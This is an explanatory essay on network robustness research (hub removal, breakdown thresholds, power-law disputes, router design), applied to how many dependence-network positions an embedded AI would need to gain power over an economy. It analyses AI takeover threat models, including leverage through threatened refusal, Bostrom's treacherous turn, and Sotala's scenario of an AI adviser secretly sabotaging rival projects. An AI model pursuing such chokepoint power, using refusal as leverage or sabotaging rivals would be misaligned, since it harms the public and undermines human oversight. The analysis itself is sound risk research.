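# Hubs and fragility in real networks, and how many positions an embedded AI would need

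## The question and the ideas it needs

Network science studies systems as sets of members and the connections between them, such as banks and the loans they make to one another, power stations and the lines that join them, or firms and their suppliers. Physicists first reported in 2000 that many such systems are barely affected when members fail at random but break apart when a few chosen members are removed. This is one of the field's best-known results, and engineers have applied it to power grids, economists to banking crises and epidemiologists to vaccination.

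It also bears on how many jobs an AI system would need to gain power over a whole economy. Suppose one system worked inside many organisations at once, paying invoices in one, scheduling lorries in another and approving loans in a third. A few well-placed jobs might be enough, or it might need thousands.

An *embedded AI* is an AI system that does work inside organisations or infrastructure that others depend on. A *dependence network* shows who relies on whom for money, goods, services or information, and a *position* is a place in that network that an organisation, a person or an AI system can hold. *Leverage* is the ability that a position gives its holder to change what others do or receive, either by acting or by refusing to act.

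### A network of twelve firms

An imaginary town has twelve firms: a bank, a haulier, a wholesaler, six shops and three farms. The bank does business with every shop and with the haulier. The haulier also does business with the wholesaler, and the wholesaler with each of the farms. There are no other business relationships. In network terms, each firm is a *node*, each business relationship is a *link*, and the number of links a node has is its *degree*. This network has eleven links, and since every link has two ends, the average degree is 22 divided by 12, or about 1.8.

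The bank, with a degree of seven, is a *hub*, a node whose degree is far above the average. Nine of the twelve firms have a single link. A large network with this pattern, in which most nodes have few links and a small minority have very many, is *heavy-tailed*. A street grid is not heavy-tailed, since nearly every junction joins three or four roads and none joins many more. A *scale-free* network is a stricter kind of heavy-tailed network, in which the share of nodes with degree *k* falls as a power of *k*. If that power is 2.5, nodes become about 5.7 times rarer each time the degree doubles, for example from ten links to twenty or from twenty to forty.

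All twelve firms can reach one another along the links, though some routes are long. The *largest component* is the biggest set of nodes that can still reach one another, and its size after a loss is the usual measure of damage. A *centrality measure* is a formula that ranks nodes by their place in the network. Degree is the simplest. *Betweenness* counts the shortest paths between other nodes that pass through a given node. For any one firm, the other eleven form 55 pairs, so a firm in this town could score at most 55.

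| Firm | Degree | Betweenness | Largest component once the firm is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 7 | 45 | 5 |
| Haulier | 2 | 28 | 7 |
| Wholesaler | 4 | 27 | 8 |
| Any shop or farm | 1 | 0 | 11 |

*Random failure* is the loss of nodes picked by chance. In this town, a single random failure hits a shop or a farm three times in four, and the other eleven firms stay connected. *Targeted removal* is the loss of nodes picked for their importance. Removing the bank leaves a largest component of five firms, and removing the wholesaler as well leaves ten firms with no links. A *dismantling set* is a set of nodes whose removal shrinks the largest component to a stated size, so the bank and the wholesaler are a dismantling set for a size of one. The *breakdown threshold* is the fraction of nodes whose removal makes the largest component collapse. Under targeted removal, this town's threshold is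 two firms in twelve, or about 17%. Two firms picked by chance would have a 1 in 66 chance of being the bank and the wholesaler.

The haulier has half the wholesaler's links, but losing it does more harm because it is the only bridge between the two halves of the town. Betweenness, unlike degree, captures this. However, removing the two firms with the highest betweenness, the bank and the haulier, would leave the wholesaler and its farms still trading in a component of four. The best pair to remove is not the two best single targets. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives a similar example from real power grids, where the lines most likely to cause a collapse need not be the largest or the most heavily loaded.

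So far the links have been *undirected*, meaning that they join two firms without recording which one needs the other. Dependence usually runs one way, and we can show this by drawing each link as an arrow from a firm to one it relies on. The shops rely on the bank for card payments, and the haulier relies on it for credit. The wholesaler relies on the haulier for transport, and the farms rely on the wholesaler for sales. If the bank stops work, the trouble can spread to all eleven other firms. Trouble at the haulier can spread to the wholesaler and the farms, but not to the shops.

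Now suppose one arrow is reversed, so that the haulier needs no credit but the bank relies on the haulier to move its cash. Trouble at the haulier can now reach all eleven other firms, while trouble at the bank can reach only the six shops. The undirected drawing, the degrees and the betweenness scores are all unchanged, but the strongest position in town has moved from the bank to the haulier. Questions about power therefore can't be answered without the direction of the links. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) draws the AI industry this way, with organisations as nodes and many of the links as one-way dependencies. It points out that such dependencies make firms more specialised and efficient but also create chokepoints, where a few actors can control the flow of assets, resources or knowledge.

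A map can also mislead depending on what counts as a node. Suppose all six shops order their stock with the same software. On the map as drawn, the shops are the least important firms in town, but a fault in that software would stop all six in one morning. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes this kind of common weakness, which hits several services at once, from disruption that spreads from one service to the next. If the map included the software supplier as a thirteenth node, the supplier would be a hub with six links, second only to the bank. The number of positions an AI system holds therefore depends on whether one counts the places where it works or the supplier that provides it.

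### Five premises

The reasoning that leads from hubs to power runs as follows.

1. Real dependence networks rest on a few hubs.
2. Losing a small set of nodes stops the network's function.
3. Available information is enough to find that set.
4. Holding such a position gives leverage.
5. AI systems will hold enough of these positions.

If all five claims are true, an embedded AI could gain power over a whole economy from a few well-chosen positions. Each claim is distinct and needs its own evidence.

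Testing whether real dependence networks rely on hubs requires maps of actual payments, supplies and services that show the number and direction of the links. Maps of web pages or friendships can't replace them, because firms may not choose suppliers the way people choose links to click. If dependence were spread evenly, with every supplier serving a couple of dozen customers, an AI system could not rely on a small set of positions and would need a number proportional to the size of the economy.

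The claim that a network has stopped functioning is stronger than the claim that its graph has broken into pieces. The evidence has to come from real outages, strikes and bankruptcies, and it has to record what people went without and for how long. If a town's bank shuts and the shops take cash for a fortnight, the payment network's largest connected component has collapsed, but people can still buy food. A network can also stop functioning with every link intact if nothing useful passes along them. Unless function is actually lost, whoever controls the hubs can cause little more than inconvenience.

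A researcher with the full map of a network can compute a good set of positions. Firms keep most of their contracts private, so the relevant test is how well someone can find one with a map that has many links missing or wrong. An AI system might land in the decisive positions by luck, because its developer sold it to the right customers. It would then hold power without knowing which refusal would matter, but the conclusion is about well-chosen positions. An AI system that cannot tell whether the haulier or the wholesaler is decisive has to hold both positions, and in a large economy such ignorance multiplies the number needed.

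Of the premises, leverage is the one that a network diagram supports least. An organisation that can disrupt a network can't necessarily win concessions by threatening to do so. Evidence of leverage would be a record of organisations in central positions that won better prices, changed a policy or forced a concession by threatening to withhold what others needed, compared with cases in which a regulator fixed the terms or the customers went elsewhere. An AI system also faces a difficulty that a bank does not, because its employer may be able to switch it off. Sienicki and Sienicki note that, in general, people who delegate a task may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing whoever does it, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Where they do, an AI system can do important work without gaining power over them.

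The last premise, about deployment, needs evidence that AI systems take consequential actions in central organisations without a person's effective approval, and that the systems in different positions would act together. Figures on how many firms use AI are weak evidence for this, since a system that drafts emails for a bank's staff does not hold the bank's position in the network. Copies of one model might act together, but products of rival developers, installed for different purposes, might work against each other, and then no single system would hold enough positions. If people or ordinary software keep the decisive positions, the other premises describe a weakness in the economy that is unrelated to AI.

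The argument therefore fails if any one premise fails, however good the evidence for the rest. As an illustration, someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it, should give all five together about 33%. At 90% each, the figure is 59%. A striking result about hubs is therefore not enough to establish the conclusion. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about pathways to catastrophe in general: support for one step does not amount to support for the whole pathway.

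Some of the premises can also be partly true. Hubs may matter without being decisive, and a poor map may still be better than none. The weaker the claims about hubs, function and information are, the more positions the AI would need, rising from a handful towards thousands. Weakness in the claim about leverage is more serious, because adding positions doesn't help if the AI can extract nothing from any of them.

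If the argument fails, AI lacks this short cut to power, but embedded AI could still be harmful. Even if it succeeds, it may not show that humanity would be disempowered. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, observes that much of the discussion tries to establish that AI systems might seize vast amounts of power, and that it must still be shown that this would disempower humanity.

### Who makes the argument

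Several well-known accounts of AI risk use parts of this reasoning, but readers can easily overestimate how much of it they contain.

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes AI systems spreading through trains, cars, factories and military vehicles before disaster strikes. Although this looks like an embedded AI gathering positions, a different system rebels. Accidents become rarer as the embedded systems improve, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI, and researchers then release a far more capable system from its test environment. Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when a cooperative AI begins to act against its makers. In this story, the turn comes when the new system is strong enough, regardless of its place in a network.

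Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) comes closer, particularly on deployment and leverage. Carlsmith expects competition to draw people into using systems they have reason to distrust, because those who abstain lose business, elections or wars to those who do not. He then lists ways a misaligned system (one whose aims conflict with what its makers intended) might gain power. The list includes automated factories, vehicles and electrical grids, because infrastructure that runs without human labour is easier for an AI system to control. It also includes coordination among copies, and money, though how much the system could get depends partly on its "starting position". He does not claim in this list that a few hubs would be enough. He also stresses the obstacles, calling the move from seeking power to getting it "non-trivial" and finding it plausible that people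 would contain even quite harmful failures and tighten the rules afterwards.

*Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) gives both answers, few and many, to the question of how many positions an AI would need. It describes four routes by which AI systems could gain a decisive advantage over humanity. Three involve a sudden leap in capability. In the fourth, employers automate one task after another because machines are cheaper, faster or more accurate, until AI controls large parts of society. On this route, AI systems would hold many positions and would not need hubs.

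Two years later, Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018) added cases that depend on a single position. An AI system might officially only advise a corporation but in practice control it, because its advice had never been wrong and no employee would risk their job by going against it. In one scenario, Google's AI strategic adviser steers the company towards ever greater power and secretly sabotages competing AI projects until Google dominates the world. This is closer to the hub argument than anything in Bostrom or Carlsmith, but the power comes from Google's use of its own resources and from the sabotage. Sotala does not claim that the economy would stop if Google withdrew its services, or that anyone could identify the right corporation from a map of dependencies.

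Writers on *gradual disempowerment* rely least on the hub argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of their work, names Kulveit and colleagues (2025) among them and contrasts their hypothesis with older accounts of sudden takeover, in which it includes Bostrom's and Carlsmith's. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed human participation. As machines outcompete people in almost every social function, that need disappears, and human influence disappears with it. In their account, no AI system has to plan anything, coordinate with another or occupy a chokepoint. AI would, in effect, need to fill nearly all positions, and a finding that real networks have no critical hubs would not weaken their argument.

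The premises about networks come from a more technical literature. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* treats societies that use advanced AI as networks, and warns of failures that isolated systems do not suffer, such as malfunctions that spread and abrupt changes in the behaviour of the whole network. That discussion covers how such networks break, but not whether anyone gains by being in a position to break them.

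## Why random failures do little and targeted removal does much

The idea that a small set of nodes holds a large network together comes from a computer experiment that Albert, Jeong and Barabási reported in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000). They built two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, so the average degree in both was four. In the first, a computer joined pairs of nodes at random, and nearly every node ended up with a degree not far from four. We can call such a network *homogeneous*. The second network grew one node at a time, and each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. Nodes that gained an early lead tended to extend it, and the result was a scale-free network with a power, or *exponent*, of three.

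They then deleted nodes from each network, either at random or in order of degree, starting with the best connected. As they went, they measured the size of the largest component and the *average path length*, which is the number of links on the shortest route between two nodes, averaged over all pairs.

In the scale-free network, removing 5% of the nodes at random left the average path length unchanged, because most of the nodes removed were poorly connected and few routes passed through them. Removing the best-connected 5% doubled the average path length, and removing about 18% this way broke the network into small clusters. When 18% of the nodes failed at random, about 8,000 of the remaining 8,200 still formed one component. The homogeneous network has no hubs, and removing its best-connected nodes first had little more effect on path lengths than removing nodes at random.

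Albert and colleagues repeated the test on two maps of real systems. One was a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, each of them a separately run network of computers. The other was a sample of 325,729 web pages and the hyperlinks between them. On the Internet map, removing the top 2.5% of nodes more than tripled the average path length, while losing the same share at random had no effect. (Researchers have since disputed whether such maps capture the Internet's real structure.)

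| Network | Nodes | Breakdown threshold under targeted removal | Nodes removed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free model | 10,000 | 18% | 1,800 |
| Web sample | 325,729 | 6.7% | about 21,800 |
| Internet map | 6,209 | 3% | about 190 |

The last column matters for counting positions. When the physicists reran their models with 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 nodes, they got nearly the same curves, so in these models the threshold is a fixed fraction of the nodes, and the number that must be removed grows with the network. A threshold of 18% means 180 nodes in the smallest version and 3,600 in the largest. In an economy of a million firms, even the Internet map's 3% would be 30,000 firms.

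### A threshold for random failure

Percolation theory, a branch of physics, studies when a randomly damaged system stops being connected from end to end. Cohen, Erez and colleagues used it in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* (2000) to calculate the breakdown threshold of any large network with randomly placed links, given only how many nodes have each degree.

Pick any link and follow it to the node at its far end. A node with ten links sits at the end of ten times as many links as a node with one, so this walk reaches well-connected nodes more often than a random draw would. The average degree of the node it reaches is therefore higher than the plain average. It equals the mean squared degree divided by the mean degree, a ratio that physicists write as κ (kappa):

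κ = ⟨k²⟩ / ⟨k⟩

The angle brackets stand for an average over all nodes. In the town of twelve firms, the squared degrees add up to 78 and the degrees to 22, so κ is about 3.5, nearly twice the average degree of 1.8.

The walk arrived at that node by one of its links, which leaves κ − 1 links to continue along. If κ − 1 is greater than one, each step opens more than one new route on average, and the connected set grows to include a sizeable share of the network. If κ − 1 is less than one, the routes run out. A *giant component*, meaning a largest component that holds a fixed share of the nodes however big the network is, therefore exists only if κ is greater than 2. Molloy and Reed had derived this condition in 1995 by a different method, as Cohen and colleagues learned after finishing their paper.

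Now suppose that a fraction *p* of the nodes fails at random. Each onward link leads to a surviving node with probability 1 − *p*, so the average number of usable onward links falls from κ − 1 to (κ − 1)(1 − *p*). The giant component disappears when that number reaches one. Solving for *p* gives the breakdown threshold under random failure:

p_c = 1 − 1/(κ − 1)

Here κ is the value before any node fails. The derivation ignores loops of links. This is safe near the threshold, where the surviving clusters are small compared with the network, so two links from the same cluster rarely lead to the same node.

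For a homogeneous network like the one in the experiment, the mean squared degree is the square of the mean degree plus the mean degree. With a mean degree of four, that is 16 + 4 = 20, so κ is 5 and the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. In general, the threshold for such networks is 1 − 1/(mean degree), as *Statistical Mechanics of Complex Networks*, a later review by Albert and Barabási, also shows.

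The original experiment put the breakdown of the homogeneous network at about 28% of nodes removed, for both random failure and targeted removal. The correct figure for random failure at this mean degree is 75%. *Nature*, which had published the paper, printed a one-page *Erratum* to it in January 2001. The 28% figure makes homogeneous networks look fragile under any kind of loss, but they too can lose most of their nodes at random before the giant component disappears.

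Scale-free networks can lose still more. For example, a network might have one million nodes, a minimum degree of one and an exponent of 2.5, roughly the value that researchers had measured for the Internet. Cohen and colleagues estimated the largest hub's degree as the value above which they would expect only one node. This is the number of nodes raised to the power 1/(2.5 − 1), or 10,000 links. They also let degree take fractional values, which simplifies the averaging. Over degrees from 1 to 10,000, the mean degree is then about 3 and the mean squared degree about 300. So κ is about 100, and the threshold is 1 − 1/99, or about 99%.

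The squared degrees explain why this network lasts longer than the homogeneous one despite having fewer links per node. A hub with 10,000 links adds 100 million to the sum of squared degrees, about a third of the total for all million nodes. As long as a few such hubs survive, they hold a large remnant together, and a random failure is very unlikely to hit them. For any exponent between 2 and 3, κ keeps growing as the network gets larger, and the threshold approaches 100%.

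### Removing the hubs first

A scale-free network's connectivity depends on the square of each node's number of links, which protects the network against random failures but exposes it to targeted removal. Cohen, Erez and colleagues extended the calculation to the removal of the best-connected fraction *p* of the nodes in *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* (2001).

Removing the hubs lowers the largest degree left in the network, which cuts κ directly. It also removes the links that joined the remaining nodes to the hubs. Since the network's links join nodes at random, this second loss is equivalent to deleting a random share of the remaining nodes' links. *Evolution of networks* reports that random loss of links breaks a network at the same threshold as random loss of nodes. The earlier condition therefore still applies, and one only has to track κ as it falls.

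For the example with exponent 2.5 and minimum degree one, the formulas give a largest remaining degree of *p*^(−2/3) and a share of lost links of *p*^(1/3). The table shows the results for the million-node network.

| Best-connected nodes removed | Largest degree left | Share of the other nodes' links lost | κ after both effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.1% (1,000 nodes) | 100 | 10% | 9.1 |
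| 1% (10,000 nodes) | 22 | 22% | 3.9 |
| 3% (30,000 nodes) | 10 | 31% | 2.5 |
| 5.6% (56,000 nodes) | 7 | 38% | 2.0 |

Removing 5.6% of the nodes at random would lower κ only from 100 to about 94, while removing the most connected 0.1% would lower it to 9. But the giant component doesn't disappear until κ reaches 2, and that requires removing about 55,000 more nodes, most of which have no more than about two dozen links.

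Even 5.6% is too high. Cohen and colleagues again treated degree as continuous rather than as a whole number of links, which miscounts the nodes with a single link. Dorogovtsev and Mendes redid the calculation with whole numbers in *Comment on "Breakdown of the Internet under Intentional Attack"* and concluded that the original seriously overestimated the resilience of scale-free networks. Their equation gives a threshold of about 1.8% for this example, or 18,000 nodes in a million.

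The calculation reduces to a simple rule. Each node still present contributes its original degree multiplied by that degree minus one, and the giant component disappears when the total of these contributions falls to the sum of all the original degrees, including those of removed nodes. The town of twelve firms is far too small for the theory to hold strictly, but it illustrates the mechanism. The bank contributes 7 × 6 = 42, the wholesaler 12, the haulier 2, and the shops and farms nothing, for a total of 56. The original degrees add up to 22. Removing the bank reduces the total to 14, which is below 22, while removing any shop or farm leaves it at 56.

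In *Network robustness and fragility* (2000), Callaway, Newman and colleagues used a method that lets a node's chance of failure depend on its degree in any way. For a scale-free network with an exponent of 2.7, they found that removing the 1% of nodes with the most links is enough to destroy the giant component. This result also helped them resolve an apparent disagreement. Albert's group had called scale-free networks fragile because removing so small a fraction of nodes was decisive. Broder and other computer scientists had called the web robust because a giant component survived even after they removed every page above a surprisingly low degree. Callaway and colleagues plotted the same data both ways and showed that both groups were right, since the 1% that must be removed includes every node with more than ten links.

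Whether such a network counts as fragile depends on what the attacker finds difficult. If each node takes the same effort to remove, a targeted 1% takes far less effort than the 90% or more that random failure would require. But if the attacker must obtain each position separately, one with eleven links may be as hard to get as one with ten thousand, and the attacker still needs every position in the 1%.

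Paths through a network can become much longer well before it breaks apart. In a well-connected network, the average path length grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes, but Cohen and colleagues argue that near the threshold it grows with the square root of the number of nodes in the largest component. For a component of 10,000 nodes with a mean degree of four, the logarithm gives about 7 steps and the square root gives 100. Messages could still get through, but only by much longer routes. An attacker who wants delay and expense rather than complete fragmentation could therefore stop short of the threshold.

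Albert and Barabási describe a similar contrast in Solé and Montoya's work on food webs, in which the nodes are species and the links show which species eat which. The threshold formula predicts that these webs would withstand the random loss of about 95% of their species. When Solé and Montoya removed the most connected species one after another, the largest component vanished once about 20% were gone.

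### What moves the thresholds

*Network resilience* (2020), a review, still repeats the figure of 99% for random failure in the Internet. The figure depends heavily on the size of the largest hub, which can differ greatly between networks of the same size and exponent.

In *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures*, Link, LaViolette and colleagues simulated networks of about a million nodes with an exponent of 2.5 and a minimum degree of one, as in the example above. The giant component disappeared when about 90% of the nodes had failed. They attribute part of the difference to better accounting for orphans, surviving nodes that have lost all their neighbours. Most of it seems to come from the size of the largest hub. Their method of generating networks excludes any degree that fewer than one node would be expected to have, which caps the largest hub at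 about 220 links instead of 10,000. With that cap and whole-number degrees, the threshold formula also gives about 90%.

Callaway and colleagues got an even lower threshold, about 83%, by making nodes with more than about 100 links increasingly rare. They reasoned that no real network can follow a pure power law indefinitely. Some cut-off is realistic for an economy, since a firm can serve only so many customers. Such a network would still withstand most random failures, because losing four nodes in five by chance is an extreme event. But the claim that these networks are nearly indestructible depends on hubs that may be larger than any in real systems.

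The giant component may also be small by the time a network reaches the threshold. In simulations by Link and colleagues, it held only about 60% of the nodes before any failed. After half of the nodes had failed, it held about 25% of the survivors, or one in eight of the original nodes. A giant component still existed in the mathematical sense, but most of the surviving nodes were outside it. Link and colleagues conclude that if real networks like the Internet are robust, the power law is unlikely to be the reason.

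Cohen and colleagues noted that raising the minimum degree makes a network more robust to targeted removal, and the rule from Dorogovtsev and Mendes gives the size of the effect. With an exponent of 2.5, raising the minimum from one link to two increases the threshold from about 2% to about 14%, so an attacker must remove more than seven times as many nodes. In a network of firms, this would mean that every firm with a single partner had found a second. The change also more than doubles the average degree, so the added protection requires many more links.

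The degree exponent affects random failure and targeted removal differently. For random failure, a higher exponent means fewer hubs and an earlier breakdown. Link and colleagues calculated thresholds of about 90% at an exponent of 2.5, 58% at 3 and 25% at 3.3. With a minimum degree of one, there is no giant component to destroy once the exponent exceeds about 3.48. For targeted removal, the threshold stays at a few per cent or less across the whole range and falls towards both ends. Near the upper end, it falls because the network is barely connected to begin with. Near an exponent of 2, a few nodes have degrees comparable to the size of the entire network, and Cohen and colleagues found that the fraction of nodes needed to break the network approaches zero as it grows. Only this last case in the theory fits the picture of a handful of decisive positions, and it requires hubs that connect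 directly to a large share of all other nodes.

Hubs also account for less of the damage than the original experiment suggests, because targeted removal is effective against homogeneous networks too. For a homogeneous network with a mean degree of four, the rule from Dorogovtsev and Mendes gives a targeted threshold of about 36%, less than half the 75% for random failure. The original experiment's figure of 28% is roughly in line with this, particularly since Albert's group updated the ranking after every removal, which the rule does not do. The scale-free model with the same mean degree broke at 18%, so hubs reduced the number of nodes an attacker needed to remove by between a third and a half. They make a larger difference in sparser networks. Counted in whole numbers of links, the network with an exponent of 2.5 and a minimum degree of one has a mean degree of about 1.9, not the 3 that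 the smooth approximation gave. Its targeted threshold is about 2%, against 10% for a homogeneous network with the same mean degree.

Magnien, Latapy and Guillaume (2009) reached a similar view in *Impact of Random Failures and Attacks on Poisson and Power-Law Random Networks*, after working through the proofs and running extensive experiments. They accept the basic results as true and important, but judge the contrasts between failures and attacks, and between the two types of network, "much less striking than generally thought". The arithmetic supports them especially on the first contrast. In the million-node example, the 1.8% of nodes that an attacker removes hold about a quarter of all the link ends in the network, so the targeted removal is not small when measured by connections lost.

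## Whether real networks have critical hubs

The thresholds in the previous section came from networks that physicists generated on a computer or described with a formula. They apply to a real network only if its degrees vary enough for some nodes to be hubs and those hubs are positioned so that the rest of the network depends on them. Researchers have argued for two decades about how degrees vary, mostly about whether they follow a power law. They have paid less attention to where the hubs are, although this matters more for counting decisive positions.

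### How common power laws are

A power law appears as a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. In *Rare and everywhere*, a commentary on the dispute, Holme (2019) recalls that researchers used to plot a network's degrees this way and call the distribution a power law if the line looked straight enough. But several other distributions also look nearly straight over the range of degrees found in a real network.

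In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) used statistical tests instead of judging by eye, and applied them to 928 sets of network data from biology, social life, technology, transport and information. For each network, they found the part of the upper tail that a power law fitted best and ignored the nodes with fewer links. They then tested whether the fit was plausible and whether any of four other distributions fitted the same nodes better. Many data sets yield several versions of a network, such as one for incoming links and one for outgoing links, so the criteria for calling a data set scale-free also specify how many versions must pass.

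Only 4% of the data sets qualified for the strongest category. It required at least 90% of a data set's versions to have a plausible power law that covered 50 nodes or more and had an exponent between 2 and 3, and at least 95% to have no alternative that fitted better. The share rose to 10% when only half of the versions had to qualify, and to 29% when a plausible fit could have any exponent and cover any number of nodes. In 49% of the data sets, there was neither a plausible power law nor one that at least matched the alternatives. A *log-normal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the degree follows a bell curve, fitted as well as a power law or better in 88% of cases.

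The sample is lopsided, since 28% of the data sets describe the growth of fungi and slime moulds, and none of these is scale-free. Leaving them out raises the share of data sets in the strongest category only to 5%. The differences between fields are larger, with 28% of technological networks but no social networks reaching the second-highest category. All three airport networks and 46 of the 49 road networks failed every test. None of the five fields is trade or finance, so the survey offers little direct evidence about payment or supply networks.

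*Analysis and Resilience of the U.S. Flight Network* (2025) still uses the older method. It fits a line to the degrees of American airports, obtains an exponent of 1.89 and infers that the network is susceptible to attacks on its hubs. But as Broido and Clauset point out, the fitting procedure returns an exponent for any network, whether or not a power law describes it. The exponent is therefore poor evidence that air travel depends on a few airports, though that may well be true.

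Several groups replied that Broido and Clauset had set an unrealistic standard. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, compare the search for exact power laws to expecting Newton's laws to give clean results in a world with friction. They allow the share of nodes with more than *k* links to be

ℓ(k) × k^(−α)

where ℓ is any function that varies so slowly that, for very large *k*, doubling *k* leaves it almost unchanged. The exponent in the sense used so far is α + 1. They applied three methods of estimating it to 115 networks, and counted a network as power-law if all three gave an exponent below 5. By this standard, 49% of the undirected networks qualified.

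The looser definition concerns degrees larger than any in the data, so no test on a finite network can confirm or reject it, as Voitalov and colleagues themselves explain. The exponent limit of 5, which they call arbitrary, also admits networks with no large hubs. In the earlier million-node example, raising the exponent from 2.5 to 5 would shrink the largest hub from 10,000 links to about 32.

Serafino, Cimini and colleagues (2019), in *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects*, tested 185 networks on the principle that if a pattern has no characteristic scale, a random part of the network should show it too. They randomly sampled a quarter, half and three-quarters of each network's nodes and checked whether the degree distributions fell on one curve after rescaling. They classed 27% of the networks as strongly scale-free, 23% as weakly scale-free and 50% as not scale-free.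 Ten of the thirteen computer networks were strongly or weakly scale-free, but ten of the twelve infrastructure networks were neither, possibly because connections there are expensive to build. The method can't distinguish a power law from a very broad log-normal.

Artico, Smolyarenko and colleagues (2020) give the highest estimate in *How rare are power-law networks really?* They tested whether the tail of each network resembled that of a network grown by a form of *preferential attachment*, the growth rule behind Albert's scale-free model, and almost 65% of the networks passed. The range from 4% to 65% therefore reflects how each group defined a power law, as well as which networks it chose.

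Even with an agreed definition, the classification can depend on how the exponent is fitted. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, refitted 3,440 lists of degrees from Broido and Clauset's collection. In 10.6% of them, two standard fitting procedures gave exponents on opposite sides of 3. This boundary matters because, below it, the theoretical threshold for random failure approaches 100% as a network grows. For one network of scientific co-authors, the exponent was about 4 or about 7, depending on how much of the tail the procedure could use.

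Holme explains the disagreement as one between researchers who think of scale-free networks as ideals of infinite size and others who mean the finite networks they study. For practical purposes, he follows Stumpf and Porter's principle that knowing whether a distribution is heavy-tailed matters far more than knowing whether a power law fits it.

### Why a heavy tail is enough

The earlier formulas bear Holme out. Anyone with a list of a network's degrees can calculate both breakdown thresholds without fitting a curve.

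Suppose a network has 10,000 nodes and log-normal degrees with a mean of four, and the logarithm of the degree has a standard deviation of one. The typical node then has two or three links, and about two-thirds of nodes have between one and seven. The table shows the results of the earlier formulas for this network, a homogeneous one, and the scale-free growth model with an exponent of three.

| Network of 10,000 nodes, mean degree four | Links of the best-connected node | Threshold, random failure | Threshold, targeted removal |
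|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | about 13 | 75% | 36% |
| Log-normal | about 100 | 89% | 19% |
| Scale-free, exponent 3 | about 245 | 91% | 17% |

The log-normal network behaves almost exactly like the scale-free one, although its largest hub has fewer than half as many links. Both withstand random failure better than the homogeneous network, but under targeted removal both break at about half the homogeneous network's threshold. A few dozen nodes with 50 or 100 links are enough to raise the mean squared degree, and removing them lowers it, whatever distribution the tail follows. Networks of this kind would therefore still show the robust-yet-fragile pattern even if Broido and Clauset are right about every power law.

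The exact shape of the tail matters more for the claim that a handful of nodes could be decisive, because that requires an exponent close to 2 and enormous hubs. If most exponents lay between 2 and 3, the mean squared degree divided by the square of the mean degree should rise steeply with network size. Broido and Clauset found little evidence of such a trend across 3,662 lists of degrees, and some networks with a few hundred nodes had higher ratios than networks thousands of times larger. Individual networks may still have giant hubs, but size alone is not enough reason to assume that an economy has them.

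### The same degrees, wired differently

All of these thresholds assume that links join nodes at random once the degrees are fixed. Real links may follow a plan, which a list of degrees doesn't record. *The structure and function of complex networks*, a review, notes that the term *scale-free* refers only to the degree distribution, and that other properties of the network usually do have a scale.

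The town of twelve firms shows how much the arrangement of links can matter. Suppose the bank and the wholesaler start doing business directly. The haulier keeps dealing with the bank but stops dealing with the wholesaler, and one of the bank's shops switches from the bank to the haulier. Every firm has as many links as before, but losing the haulier now leaves ten firms connected instead of seven, because the haulier no longer joins the two halves of the town.

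Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, use a measure that distinguishes such networks. For each link, multiply the degrees of the nodes at its two ends, then add up the products:

s = sum of (degree of one end × degree of the other end), over all links

S = s / (the largest s that any connected network with the same degrees can have)

S is high when hubs link to other hubs. In the original town *s* is 76, and in the rewired town it is 91, which is the maximum for those degrees. So S rises from 0.84 to 1, although each firm still has the same number of links.

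Doyle and colleagues built four small networks of *routers*, the machines that pass data along the Internet. All four had the same degrees, which followed a power law, but they were wired very differently.

| Wiring | S | Throughput, bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs linked to one another at the centre | 1.0 | 4.89 × 10⁹ |
| Typical of preferential attachment | 0.61 | low |
| Engineered, with hubs at the edge | 0.34 | 5.76 × 10¹¹ |
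| A chain of routers, badly designed | 0.33 | low |

*Throughput* is the most traffic that a network can carry. The calculation assumes that every pair of end users exchanges traffic in proportion to the product of their demands, and that data takes the shortest route. All the traffic is then increased together until some router reaches its capacity. The engineered network carried about 118 times as much as the hub-centred one, where the central hubs filled up while most other routers carried little traffic. The chain had the lowest S but also performed badly, so a low S doesn't guarantee a good design.

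Doyle and colleagues also compared how the hub-centred and engineered networks performed when routers failed. They deleted routers one at a time, starting with those whose loss did the most damage, until about 20% were gone. After each deletion they rerouted the traffic, kept the surviving routers to their original capacities and measured how much of the original traffic still got through. The hub-centred network collapsed, as Albert's group would have predicted. The engineered network kept much of its performance, and even after heavy damage it carried more traffic than the hub-centred network had carried intact. Its performance fell most when it lost core routers with few links. Losing a high-degree router at the edge cut off only that router's own users, who had little bandwidth.

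### Why engineers put the hubs at the edge

A router can process only so much data per second. If its capacity is 100 units, it can serve ten links of ten units each or a thousand links of a tenth of a unit each, but not a thousand links of ten units each. A router that carries traffic between distant cities needs fast links, so it can have only a few, while one that collects traffic from households can have many because each household sends little.

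Cable costs have the same effect. Longer links cost more to install and run, and they can take up most of a national network's budget. Operators therefore merge the traffic of many users near where they live and send it over a few shared long-distance lines. Towards the core of the network, links become longer and faster, and routers handle more data but have fewer connections.

Doyle and colleagues checked this reasoning against the published map of Abilene, an American academic network whose core joined routers in eleven cities through a sparse mesh of fast links. The core had no high-degree hubs. They report that regional academic networks and commercial providers had the same general design, although they could not publish the commercial providers' details because these were confidential.

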